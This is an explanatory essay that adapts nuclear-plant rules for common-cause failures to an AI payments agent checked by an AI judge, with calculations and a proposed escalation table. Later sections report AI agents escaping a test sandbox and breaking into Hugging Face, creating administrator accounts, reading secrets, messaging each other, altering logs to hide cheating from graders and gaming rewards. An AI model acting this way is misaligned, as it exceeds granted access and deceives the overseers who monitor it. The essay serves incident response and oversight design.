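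When both the agent and the judge raise an alarm, the potential losses are another reason to act early. If both alarms are true, both layers are degraded, and the losses are the same whether there is one cause or two. Based on the earlier figures, the office would then be making about 26 extra bad payments a day.

Suppose that a shared cause always produces two true alarms, but that half of all other alarms are false. Two coincidental alarms are then both true a quarter of the time. If a shared cause occurs on one day in 1,000, the probability that both layers are degraded is 96%, and the expected loss is 25 extra bad payments a day. If it occurs on one day in 100,000, the probability is 38%, and the expected loss is about ten a day. Shared causes are 100 times rarer in the second case, but the expected loss is only 2.5 times smaller. The calculation leaves out cases where the judge is faulty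 but the agent is sound, and the smaller losses when only one alarm is true.

A double alarm can therefore justify a stronger response, such as holding a day's payments, even when coincidence is the most likely explanation. This delays about 333 payments, most of them good, but such a hold is usually easy to reverse.

The same evidence does not justify a response that works only under one diagnosis, because even 20-to-one odds in favour of a shared cause would not show which cause it was. If the office assumes fraud, it may freeze dozens of suppliers' accounts and call the police while the bad policy file stays in use.

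### What else the office should doubt

After a double alarm, the judge's clearances are much weaker evidence that a payment is good. A sound judge allows 10% of bad payments and 99.6% of good ones, so its "allow" reduces the odds that a payment is bad by a factor of ten. A degraded judge that allows 80% of bad payments reduces those odds by a factor of only 1.25, so a payment it clears is hardly safer than an unchecked one.

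This applies to past clearances as well, back to the last test that gave good reason to think the judge was sound. If that test was ten days ago and both layers failed right after it, about 270 of the roughly 3,250 payments the office has made since then are bad. The office can't rely on those clearances unless the judge's alarm turns out to be false.

The office should also lower its estimate of how reliable any remaining layer is, if the suspected cause could have reached that layer too. The NRC shows how large this effect can be for a pair of similar components. Let Q be the probability that a component fails, α₁ the share of failure events that involve only one component, and α₂ the share that involve both. Then:

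P(both fail, given that one has failed from a known deficiency) = α₁Q + α₂

If Q is 1% and α₂ is 5%, the second component has about a 6% chance of failing given that the first has failed, six times its usual failure rate. The chance is higher because the first failure is evidence that a cause that could affect both is present, not because the second component has changed.

Suppose the office also has a rule engine that is broken 0.5% of the time and reads the same policy file as the agent and the judge. If a shared cause is 95% likely, and 30% of shared causes would also break the rule engine, the probability that it is broken rises to about 29%. If a shared cause is only 17% likely, the probability is still about 5%. The bank's own fraud checks share nothing with the agent or the judge, so they are as reliable as before.

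Testing the rule engine helps, but a pass does not restore full confidence. If the test finds 80% of faults, a pass lowers the probability that the engine is broken from 29% to about 7.5%, still 15 times the usual figure. When the NRC rates how serious a past deficiency was, it gives no credit for a successful test of the remaining components. Otherwise, it argues, any event that did not end in core damage would appear to have carried no risk. That argument makes sense for judging a past event, but an office deciding whether to send payments today should count a passed test as some reassurance. Power companies have repeatedly questioned the NRC's approach, which the agency accepts can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

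A remaining layer may also fail in a way that is harder to notice. The older routing software that Cloudflare's engineers switched to had the same weakness as the new version. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero without returning errors, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. An engineer watching only the error rate would have thought the service had recovered.

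Finally, repairing one component may leave the cause in place. At one US nuclear plant, an emergency diesel generator failed to start because fresh paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Although nobody had recently painted the other generator, the NRC did not consider the failure isolated, because the plant had not checked that the generator still worked after maintenance, and that omission could have affected either generator in some other way. Removing the paint would repair one generator without changing the practice. In another NRC example, a page is missing from an emergency procedure, and the agency expects the plant to replace the page and review how it controls its documents.

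The same kind of mistake in the payments office would be to correct the approval limit in the agent's instructions and close the case. If the real cause is that anyone can edit the policy without a second person's approval, the next bad edit could remove the rule about new bank accounts. Sometimes the cause undoes the repair almost at once. Cloudflare's engineers had to stop the automatic process as well as replace the bad file, because by then every server in the database group was producing bad files, and a new one would have overwritten the replacement within minutes.

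How far back to look for the cause is a matter of judgement. The NRC defines deficiencies broadly, using terms such as "inadequate test control", because plants have spent considerable effort showing that their other machines did not contain the same faulty part. But a definition that broad makes almost any two failures at one plant look related, so the payments office would do better to stop at the earliest cause it could change.

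### When two alarms are only two tickets

An engineer might object that the office already has one procedure for a faulty agent and another for a faulty judge, so a double alarm needs only two separate tickets. Treating it as more than that takes staff time and delays payments, and two faults can coincide by chance.

The objection is strongest when the alarms are noisy. If the agent's alarm goes off falsely on one day in ten and the judge's on one day in 20, both go off by coincidence on one day in 200. If a shared cause sets off both on one day in 1,000, coincidence is five times as likely as a shared cause, and the office would hold payments needlessly nearly twice a year. Staff would soon learn to ignore double alarms, including one from a real joint failure, so the better remedy is to make each alarm more reliable. At the original rates, a coincidental double alarm happens about once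 in 55 years, so overreacting to one does negligible harm.

The objection also holds once the office has found a separate cause for each alarm and shown that neither cause could have affected the other layer. Suppose the judge failed its test because its password had expired, and the transfers came back because a large supplier had closed its bank account without telling anyone. The system blocked payments until someone renewed the password, so no unchecked payment went out. Neither fault has anything to do with the policy file, the model or the people who maintain them. The office can treat the two faults as ordinary repairs.

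But it usually learns this only after some hours of investigation, while the bad payments go out. It is safer to open one incident and split it into two tickets when the evidence allows than to open two tickets and hope somebody notices the connection.

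## How nuclear plants escalate when a second layer is lost

Operators at US nuclear plants have written rules for what to do when a second safety system fails or is suspected of failing, so they don't have to decide during the incident. Some rules set repair deadlines, and others set the level of emergency the plant declares. Both become much stricter once a second layer is in doubt.

### When one backup generator is out

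A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The electricity normally comes from the grid, and emergency diesel generators are the backup. A plant typically has at least two generators per reactor. Each powers one train, a set of safety equipment that can keep the fuel cool on its own.

Each plant's licence contains technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work and what operators must do when it doesn't. A generator that might not run when needed is inoperable, whether it has broken down or a mechanic has taken it apart. The standard rule for one inoperable generator appears in the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Compliance and Safety Concerns* (2011), a set of slides from a group that represents reactor owners. It sets these deadlines:

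- Within 1 hour, and every 8 hours after that, operators check the power lines from the grid.
- If a pump on the other train is already out, they have 4 hours before they must also count its partner, which has lost its backup power, as inoperable.
- Within 24 hours, they either show that the other generator does not share the cause of the failure or start it as a test.
- Within 72 hours, they repair the first generator.

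The third deadline is the most useful for an operator of AI systems. If the judge in the payments office fails its daily test, somebody should check whether the agent has the same fault before the judge's repair is finished. According to the task force, no other part of the technical specifications requires such a check, so even nuclear plants do not apply the idea to every pair of components.

Some plants' licences allow seven days for repairs instead of 72 hours. One of these also set a limit of 14 days after the plant first fell short of its power requirements, so that a series of overlapping faults could not extend the outage indefinitely. The same licence temporarily allowed 14 days for a generator that was unavailable only because workers were cleaning and coating its fuel tank. It was reasonable to give operators more time because they knew the cause and that it had not spread.

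NRC's *Diesel Reliability* describes a proposal to let plants keep a generator out of service for more than 72 hours when a repair needed longer, in return for a yearly limit on total outage time. The limit would have depended on the least reliable generator still in service. An office could likewise let a reliable agent run longer without its judge than an unreliable one.

### When both generators are out

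When both backup generators are out, one licence gives operators about two hours to restore either of them before they must begin shutting down the reactor. The reactor may be running normally, with the grid supplying all the power it needs, but the deadline is short because the grid is the only source left.

A general rule, LCO 3.0.3, also covers situations that the specific rules do not. An LCO, or limiting condition for operation, is a requirement the plant must meet while it runs. If the plant does not meet one, and operators either have no instruction for that situation or cannot carry it out in time, they have one hour to start shutting down. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, the chain reaction must normally stop within 7 hours, and the reactor must reach cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 200°F (93°C), within 37 hours.

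| Situation | Time limit | What operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| One generator out | 24 hours | Rule out the same cause in the other generator, or test it |
| One generator out | 72 hours in the standard rule, seven days in some licences | Repair it |
| Both generators out | About 2 hours in one licence | Restore one or begin to shut down |
| A requirement not met and no workable instruction | 1 hour | Begin to shut down |

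Under LCO 3.0.3, a plant shuts down by default when failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. Most companies that run agents could write a similar rule in one sentence, and it would cover the joint failures missing from their list of shared causes.

A rough calculation helps to explain the large gap between 72 hours and 2. Suppose a generator fails to start 1% of the time. Suppose also that after one generator fails, the other has a 6% chance of failing until someone rules out a shared cause, as in the earlier example based on the NRC's formula. Multiplying each period by the chance that no generator would start gives a measure of exposure to a grid failure, in hours without any backup:

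both generators out for 2 hours: 2 × 1 = 2.0

one out for 72 hours, shared cause ruled out after 24: 24 × 0.06 + 48 × 0.01 = 1.9

one out for 72 hours, shared cause never ruled out: 72 × 0.06 = 4.3

On these figures, three days with one generator out and a check on the other are about as risky as two hours with both out. The close match is a coincidence, since the percentages are only illustrative. Three-quarters of the exposure in the second line comes from the first 24 hours, before the check is complete. If operators could finish the check in one hour, the total would fall from 1.9 to 0.8. Testing an agent for a fault found in its judge may take only about an hour, so the office has good reason to do it immediately.

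### The argument over the 24-hour check

Since the mid-1970s, plants have had to start the second generator when the first is out. The NRC introduced the 24-hour period in 1984. A later letter recommended 8 hours, but exempted cases where the first generator was out for planned maintenance, because of a failed support system, or because of a part that could be tested separately. The standard rule then went back to 24 hours without the exemptions.

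The task force argued in 2011 that the check could harm safety. Operators often don't know the cause within 24 hours, so they assume the most likely one. In the task force's example, a generator fails during a test run, and operators use the early evidence to rule out a shared cause in time. Thirty hours after the failure, they learn they were wrong about the cause. The 24-hour deadline has passed, so they must stop the reactor within six hours, even though the second generator may be sound and they still have 42 hours to repair the first.

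The cause of a generator failure can be hard to find. INEL, a government laboratory in Idaho, studied generators that had failed when a plant unexpectedly needed them. Some failed because temperature and pressure switches intermittently triggered an automatic shutdown. In about half of the instrument and control failures, troubleshooting found no cause, and staff restarted the generator without repairing anything.

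Operators can start the second generator instead of determining whether it shares the cause of the first one's failure. The task force objected that frequent starts wear the generator out, and that a successful start does not prove there is no shared cause or that the generator will work next time. Testing does not wear out an agent or a judge, although each test may reveal some of the secret cases. But passing a test is just as inconclusive for a judge, because the test may not contain the kind of payment the judge has started to miss.

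The task force's best evidence was that a review of event reports from 2005 to 2010 found no case in which a shared cause had made the second generator inoperable too. Plants reported having a generator out an average of 27 times a year per reactor, or about 14,000 times across 104 reactors in five years. In one case, a test found the second generator inoperable for an unrelated reason, but the next routine test would have revealed the problem anyway.

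If all 14,000 occasions had been failures, the chance that a failure had a shared cause would very likely be below 1 in 4,700. But the figure includes every occasion on which a generator was inoperable, and the older exemptions suggest that many of these were for maintenance. If only one in twenty was a failure, only 700 could have revealed a shared cause, and the upper limit rises to about 0.4%. Even then, the 6% in the calculation above would be far too high for these generators, and the 24-hour check would reduce exposure by only about a fifth. The owners would benefit from a looser rule, but they have a strong case that the check rarely finds anything.

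One alternative they proposed was to start the 24-hour clock only when someone identifies a possible shared cause. This would spare plants many needless evaluations, but if troubleshooting found no cause, as in the failures INEL describes, the clock might never start. A payments office should start its clock at the first alarm, because it has no record of thousands of uneventful checks to justify the risk of waiting.

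### When the control room loses its instruments

Federal regulations also require each plant to have a scheme for classifying emergencies. Most of the detail comes from NEI 99-01, a model scheme by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), which is Revision 6 of the model, gives the four levels set by the NRC:

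- An Unusual Event indicates a potential reduction in the plant's safety. It puts the operating staff in a state of readiness.
- An Alert involves an actual or potential substantial reduction in safety. It makes emergency staff available in case the situation gets worse.
- A Site Area Emergency involves actual or likely major failures of functions that protect the public.
- A General Emergency is the most severe level.

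An emergency action level is an observable threshold, fixed in advance, that puts the plant in one of these classes. After declaring an emergency, a plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes.

Under Revision 6, a plant declared an Unusual Event if it unexpectedly lost control-room indications, such as the reactor's water level or pressure, for 15 minutes or longer. Revision 7, published in September 2024, drops this requirement. NEI (2024) explains that the safety risk is too low to require an emergency declaration. Staff can identify the failed equipment and compensate for it using ordinary procedures, without activating the emergency plan.

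Revision 7 still requires an Alert if the indications disappear during a reactor trip or a safety injection. A trip is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, and a safety injection pumps emergency cooling water into it. In either case, conditions change in several safety systems at once, and operators need to see whether those systems are working.

Revision 6 had also required an Alert if the indications disappeared during any of three other disturbances, including a sudden drop of more than 25% in reactor power. NEI removed these because they are serious enough for an Alert only if they lead to a trip or an injection. It added that operators often could not tell exactly when such a disturbance had started without a detailed search of the computer logs, which would probably take too long for a timely declaration. A threshold for an agent should likewise depend on something the staff can see within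 minutes, such as the judge failing its anchor test. A doubling of the agent's error rate would work poorly as a threshold because it might take a week to establish.

As at a nuclear plant, losing the judge is less serious on an ordinary day than during a change, such as the week when the agent gets a new model or many unfamiliar invoices. But the decision to drop the Unusual Event concerns instruments that operators know they have lost. A missing reading is like a judge that times out, and staff can respond by blocking payments or checking them by hand. A judge that keeps answering wrongly is more like a gauge stuck at a normal value, so dropping the Unusual Event doesn't justify a relaxed response to it.

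### Which plants use Revision 7

NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) endorses Revision 7 as an acceptable way to develop a classification scheme. NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025), the official notice, dates the endorsement to 25 September 2025. Plants don't have to adopt Revision 7, and those that want to switch must apply for a licence change, so a given site may still use Revision 6 or an older scheme.

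Details of Revision 7 are also still under discussion. For boiling-water reactors that fail to shut down, Revision 7 treats a low water level as the sign of inadequate cooling, but the plants' emergency procedures recognize that enough steam flow can also cool the fuel. Young (2026), in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, proposed that operators should have to see both low water and too little steam flow before declaring a Site Area Emergency on this ground. In the version dated 10 June 2026, the NRC's answer was still marked "TBD". In July 2026, the NRC also proposed a broader rule that would make performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor.

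### Counting what is left

Three barriers separate a reactor's radioactive material from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel (the cladding), the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water (the reactor coolant system), and the containment building. Each plant has thresholds for deciding whether a barrier is lost or potentially lost, and the emergency level rises with the number of barriers affected. The NEI model grades the loss of electrical power similarly.

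| Level | Barriers | Electrical power, while the reactor is operating |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | No general rule | No grid power for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Cladding or coolant system lost or threatened | Only one source left for 15 minutes |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or threatened | No grid or generator power for 15 minutes |
| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or threatened | No grid or generator power, and inadequate cooling of the fuel |

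A plant declares an Alert when it is down to one power source, even though everything connected to that source still works, because one more failure would cut all power. This suggests grading an incident involving an agent and its judge by how many layers could still stop a bad payment. After three alarms about the judge, the agent may still be sound and the bank's fraud checks still in place, but a single fault that affects both the agent and the judge may leave only the bank's checks.

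The same loss can also matter less when the system is already in a safer state. Revision 6 required an Unusual Event if a reactor in cold shutdown had only one power source left. Revision 7 requires no declaration, because the reactor is cool and has plenty of water. Similarly, if the payments office has already stopped all payments, it won't lose money if the judge fails too.

Two conditions that each justify an Alert can together justify a higher level. A plant declares an Alert if operators evacuate the control room and run the plant from other panels, or if the cladding or the coolant system is lost. If either barrier is lost or threatened while the control room is empty, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency, because operators may have more trouble controlling the equipment they need. This is the nearest nuclear counterpart to a degraded agent with a degraded judge, since one condition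 is the damage and the other makes that damage harder to manage.

Revision 7 also has a rule for a single event that affects more than one layer. Under Revision 6, an earthquake, flood, fire or similar event led to an Alert if it caused signs of degraded performance in one safety train or visibly damaged a safety component. Revision 7 requires signs of degraded performance in one train and either degraded performance or visible damage in a second, which can belong to a different system. Operators therefore don't have to wait for the second train to fail if it is visibly damaged. By the same reasoning, if a bad policy edit has made the judge miss payments and the office sees in the log that the agent loaded the same file, the office has grounds to escalate before it confirms that the agent has made a bad proposal.

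### Deciding in advance what else to look at

A plant declares an Unusual Event if an earthquake exceeds the operating basis earthquake, the strongest shaking in which the plant should be able to keep running safely. Operators normally check this with seismic instruments. Revision 7 adds a backup criterion for when those instruments are out of service, for example for maintenance. The plant then declares an Unusual Event if people in the control room feel what may be an earthquake and somebody confirms it in a way the shift manager or emergency director considers appropriate.

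NEI had already discussed this option in the notes to Revision 6. It later made the option a separate criterion so that operators could classify an earthquake quickly and accurately without the instruments. The backup is cruder because it does not measure the strength of the shaking, so it could lead to a declaration for an earthquake that the instruments would have shown to be harmless. NEI's scheme allows these extra false alarms so that operators don't miss a serious earthquake.

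In 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at the Fukushima plant, and three reactors suffered core damage. The NRC responded by ordering US plants to install a main and a backup instrument to measure the water level in each spent fuel pool. Each instrument needs its own power supply, and the display must be somewhere staff can reach after a severe event.

The payments office already has outside evidence, such as bank statements and calls to suppliers. The earthquake criterion adds a decision, made beforehand, about when to use that evidence and what result is enough to act on. For example, the office could decide that if the judge is out of service, two suppliers who deny having changed their bank accounts on the same day count as a failure of the agent. The office should also make sure staff can get the bank statement without going through the agent, just as the pool instruments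 do not share a power supply.

### What the rules have in common

These rules cover very different equipment but call for similar responses. After one layer fails, operators check the surviving layer for the same cause before the repair is complete. If a second layer is also out, they have much less time before they must move to a safer state. The emergency level depends on which failures have combined and what still works. When an instrument is missing, operators switch to evidence they chose in advance.

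An office is most likely to go wrong when copying the time limits, because neither 72 hours nor 2 hours is specific to AI systems. It could set its own limits based on its losses. On the earlier figures, a degraded agent adds about 2.7 bad payments a day, a degraded judge adds 4.7, and both together add 26. If the office accepts ten extra bad payments per incident, it has nearly four days to deal with a degraded agent, about two days for a degraded judge and only nine hours for both. It should count this time from the last good test, because the losses began before the alarm. If both failures began the previous evening, the nine hours may already have passed.

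### How far the comparison holds

A nuclear plant's rules are based on years of analysing particular accidents. Engineers have worked out what happens if the grid fails and neither generator starts, which equipment would still cool the fuel, and what readings the operators would see. Nobody has done comparable work for most agents. The office can analyse a few cases, such as a forged invoice that the judge allows, but an agent with access to email and program code can do harm in more ways than anyone can list. Even a plant's analysis can miss a serious accident, as at Fukushima, where the tsunami exceeded what the plant was designed for.

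Nuclear operators also know what state they are trying to reach. A shutdown carries some risk, which is one reason the owners objected to unnecessary ones, and a reactor in cold shutdown still needs cooling, but operators know the stages and have practised them. Stopping payments for a day is a fairly good equivalent, since the main consequences are late fees and annoyed suppliers. For an agent that is halfway through changing a database, or that helps run a chemical plant, stopping at an arbitrary point could do more harm than letting it finish the step. A two-hour deadline, or any other, is of little use for such an agent until its operator has identified a safe state.

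The largest difference is in failure data. Poloski and Sullivan (1980) sorted reports of diesel generator failures from 1976 to 1978 by type, mechanism and common cause. *EDG Failure Review 1999* (2011) combines failures from 1999 to 2001 with the number of starts and hours run by the same generators, so a failure rate can be calculated. NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* has a volume on these generators. An office with one judge incident a week would need about 270 years to match the 14,000 occasions the owners counted. It could pool records with other companies, but only if their agents and judges were similar enough.

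Generators also change slowly, so a failure rate from one decade is still informative in the next. An agent may get a new model several times a year, and error rates measured on one version can be misleading for the next, as Li found with judges of computer code. Running many test cases partly compensates by measuring how often a judge misses known kinds of bad payment, but it cannot measure how often a vendor's update or a colleague's edit will degrade both layers.

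A generator usually either runs and carries its load or does not, so "inoperable" is a workable trigger for a deadline. A judge whose catch rate has fallen from 90% to 80% still partly works, so the office has to decide what catch rate should trigger the deadline. In Revision 7, NEI moved several triggers down from Alert to Unusual Event, based partly on operating experience. An office that has just put an agent into service has no such experience, so it should start with strict limits and relax them as it builds up its own records.

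## Responding to a joint failure and returning to service

The payments office can write escalation rules as nuclear plants do, with a fixed response for each state. The table below proposes a set of these rules, which is not an established standard. The repair limits come from the earlier calculation, in which the office accepts ten extra bad payments per incident. The other entries are based on which layers still work in each state.

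| State | What keeps running | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent degraded, judge sound | The agent proposes and the judge can block. A person approves payments to new accounts or above €5,000. | The engineer on call | Restrict the agent and test the judge for the same fault within an hour. Repair the agent within four days of its last good test. |
| Judge degraded, agent sound | The agent proposes and the rule engine can block. A person approves payments to new accounts or above €1,000 and samples the rest. | The payments manager | Start the manual checks and test the agent within an hour. Repair the judge within two days of its last good test. |
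| Both degraded | The agent reads invoices and drafts payments but sends none. Staff pay urgent bills from the original records. | Anyone on call can impose the hold. Only the finance director can lift it. | Hold payments within 30 minutes unless someone shows that an alarm is false. |
| Both degraded, no outside evidence | The agent is off. Staff pay only bills that they have confirmed with the supplier by phone. | As above | Hold payments at once. |

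The last row might apply on a Sunday, when the bank's records are out of date and no supplier answers the phone. The office can't tell whether ten bad payments have gone out or a thousand, so it can't justify waiting even half an hour.

When both layers have failed, the time limit in the table is 30 minutes instead of the nine hours calculated earlier, because a fault is already twelve hours old on average when a daily test finds it.

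OpenAI adopted a similar default after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As in the table, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. But OpenAI's rule depends on a working monitor to raise the alert, whereas the table also covers a judge that has failed its own test. Under Anthropic's rule for its test environments, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts a person,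 which is faster than any response in the table.

A fixed default matters because people on call tend to assume that a running system is fine. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation, but those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

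### The joint case in order

On the Tuesday of the double alarm, the bank has reported returned transfers and the judge has failed its anchor test. The office should first stop the judge's "allow" from releasing money by setting the payment system to hold every payment until a person releases it. This includes payments that the judge has approved but the bank has not yet sent. The office can leave the judge running, acting on its blocks and ignoring its approvals, because most of its flags stayed correct even after the shared update in the earlier example.

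The office then moves the agent to a safe state by withdrawing its credentials for the bank and the supplier register, leaving it with, at most, permission to read invoices and write drafts. This may not be enough, because the agent may have created accounts of its own. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. The office should also end any session in which the agent can still act, because some agents try to get around restrictions. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying.

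Before repairing anything, somebody has to save the evidence: the invoices as they arrived, the judge's verdicts, the model named in each response, and the prompts and policy file as each layer loaded them. The copies should be kept where the agent has no write access. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

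The next task is to get outside evidence, which proved useful in OpenAI's case. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Neither company had identified the intruder from its own records alone. The payments office should likewise ask the bank for a list of all returned or disputed transfers, and call suppliers whose accounts have changed, using phone numbers from older records.

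While those calls are under way, an engineer can check the remaining layers for the same cause, starting with the rule engine if it reads the same policy file. This search can easily miss a component. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more, little-used version. The search should also extend to failures elsewhere. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluations, and it found that its models had broken into real systems too.

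Once the office has found the shared change, it can reverse it if it has a copy of the earlier state. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to undo three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards, because it had a saved version from before the behaviour appeared. An office needs the equivalent for its prompts, policy file and model versions, and should restore a version from before the fault began, which may be well before the alarm. If the cause is a new kind of forged invoice, there is no change to reverse, and the office has to improve the layers instead.

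Reversing a change can also fix only the problem that people noticed. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had compromised a shared service. They took it offline, saved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents had internet access again. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that in late May an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant this was, and they repaired the service without realising that the agents' behaviour was also a problem.

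The last step is to review what the agent did before the hold, which usually takes the most work.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

Holding a payment is fairly safe because a payment either goes out or does not. Many other tasks can be dangerous to stop partway. If someone cuts off the agent's access after it has converted 2,500 of 4,000 supplier records to a new format, the rule engine, which reads only the old format, may reject good accounts or skip its check. If the agent loses access after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, a clerk may pay the same invoice again. An agent cut off while running a pump at a chemical plant could leave a tank filling.

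The office can reduce this risk by listing, for each type of task, the points where the agent can stop without leaving anything half done. In an emergency, the agent may finish the current step if that takes seconds and the step is not the suspected harm. For longer steps, a simple program should undo the unfinished work, or a person should take over. An agent that may be pursuing a goal of its own should not get this extra time, since the office can't trust its account of how much is left.

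Developers also have to plan for stops they did not order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a customer's task when the model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to act without authorization. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which an unattended payments agent would probably use, the task stops. OpenAI expects this to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

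Agents also need a way to give up. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other companies' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. For the payments agent, a button that returns an unreadable invoice to a clerk would be enough.

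### How many bad payments may have gone out

Consider a larger company whose agent proposes 10,000 payments a day, and whose judge last passed its test six days ago. The company has 60,000 payments to triage. If the pair leaked 0.2% of them, its rate before the shared update in the earlier example, it should expect 120 bad payments among those that went out. At the rate after the update, 2.2%, it should expect 1,320:

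60,000 × 0.002 = 120

60,000 × 0.022 = 1,320

The lower figure applies if the judge's failed test was a false alarm, and the higher one if both layers failed just after the last good test. If they failed halfway through the six days, the figure is 720. The actual number could be higher than any of these. In the earlier table of four states, where the agent's error rate rose fivefold, 8% of payments were bad and went out. The same rate here would mean 4,800 bad payments.

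Reviewing 60,000 payments at three minutes each would take one person 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks of full-time work. The company should therefore start with transfers that the bank may still be able to recall, taking large amounts and new accounts first. It can also narrow down when the failure began by checking a random sample of 300 payments from one day, which will usually show whether both layers had failed by then. If the sample from the third day looks normal, the fault probably began later, and reviewers can sample the fifth day next.

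A repaired judge can do much of the remaining work. Suppose it again catches 90% of bad payments and wrongly flags 0.4% of good ones. In the worst case, that 90% includes every bad payment the faulty judge caught, and the repaired judge would flag about 1,080 of the 1,320 that the faulty judge cleared, along with 230 good ones. People could read these 1,310 payments in about 65 hours. The judge would have cleared the other 240 bad payments twice, so the company should keep checking supplier complaints and bank returns for months.

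A review of past records can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Staff later found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

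Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, so the search might have missed an incident that Claude does not recognise as one.

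### The cost of a needless halt

Whether to hold payments depends on the probability that the failure is real, the loss it would cause and the cost of delay. Suppose that delaying a payment by a day costs €2 on average in late fees and staff time, and that each bad payment loses €1,000 that the company cannot recover. A real joint failure adds 200 bad payments a day (10,000 × 0.02). If p is the probability of such a failure, holding everything for a day is worthwhile if

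p × 200 × €1,000 > 10,000 × €2

which is true when p is above 10%.

The company doesn't have to hold every payment, though. Suppose that payments to new accounts and unusually large payments make up 5% of the total but account for 60% of the losses.

| What the company holds for a day | Cost of delay | Loss avoided if the failure is real | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 500 payments | €1,000 | €120,000 | 0.8% |
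| The other 9,500 as well | €19,000 more | €80,000 more | 24% |

So even a weak suspicion justifies holding the riskiest payments, but holding the rest requires much more evidence than the overall figure of 10% implies. With these costs, a 17% chance of a shared cause would justify the partial hold but not the full one. The figures are invented, and a company that sends a few very large payments would get a different answer.

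Each day of the hold also does more harm than the last. Suppliers will tolerate a day's delay, but after two weeks some will stop delivering. The company should therefore use the first day to find out whether the failure is real. Five people can review a sample of 300 payments in a morning, and the result will usually be enough to decide whether to continue the hold.

Real incidents provide only rough figures for the cost of stopping a run or letting it continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimate that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The estimate excludes staff time, delays and the damage to Hugging Face. Stopping one evaluation run on 27 June would almost certainly have cost less. But we can't judge whether the staff on call made a bad decision without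 knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

### Conditions for restarting

During the emergency, it makes sense for an office to withdraw credentials, restore the old policy file and change the judge's prompt all at once. It should later reverse these measures one at a time, because if it reverses them together and errors return, nobody will know which reversal was responsible.

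The office should test the judge before the agent, because it needs the judge to assess the agent, and people can assess the judge on its own. The test should use cases labeled by people, including some of the bad payments that got through, since the agent and the judge are both known to have missed those. Engineers who rewrite the judge's prompt to catch these payments should set half of them aside for the test.

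Suppose the test contains 200 bad payments and the judge passes if it misses no more than 30. A judge that misses 10% of bad payments in the long run will fail about 1% of the time, and one that misses 20% will pass about 4% of the time. The test also needs good payments, because otherwise a judge that blocks everything would pass.

The agent then returns with limited permissions. For example, it could draft payments only to existing suppliers and have no access to the supplier register. A person would release each payment. To tell whether the agent's error rate is back to 2% or still at 4%, people need to check about 1,000 drafts. If the office treats 29 or more bad drafts as a failure, it will be wrong about 3% of the time, whether the true rate is 2% or 4%. The check takes 50 hours, but people would have to read these drafts before releasing them anyway.

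This stage also provides the first data on how the agent and judge perform together. The judge reviews the agent's drafts but cannot release them. A sound agent will make about 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, and the judge should miss about two of them if its miss rate for this agent is 10%, or about eleven if the rate is still 55%. The office should then send forged and duplicate invoices through the whole system and count how many get past both layers. The pair can fail this test even if each layer passed alone, which would suggest that a shared weakness remains or that the repaired agent's work is unfamiliar to the judge.

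The agent should regain the power to send payments only after that, starting with small amounts. Model updates should wait until the pair has run normally for some time. If a vendor forces an update during the restart, the office has to repeat the tests for whichever layer the update affects.

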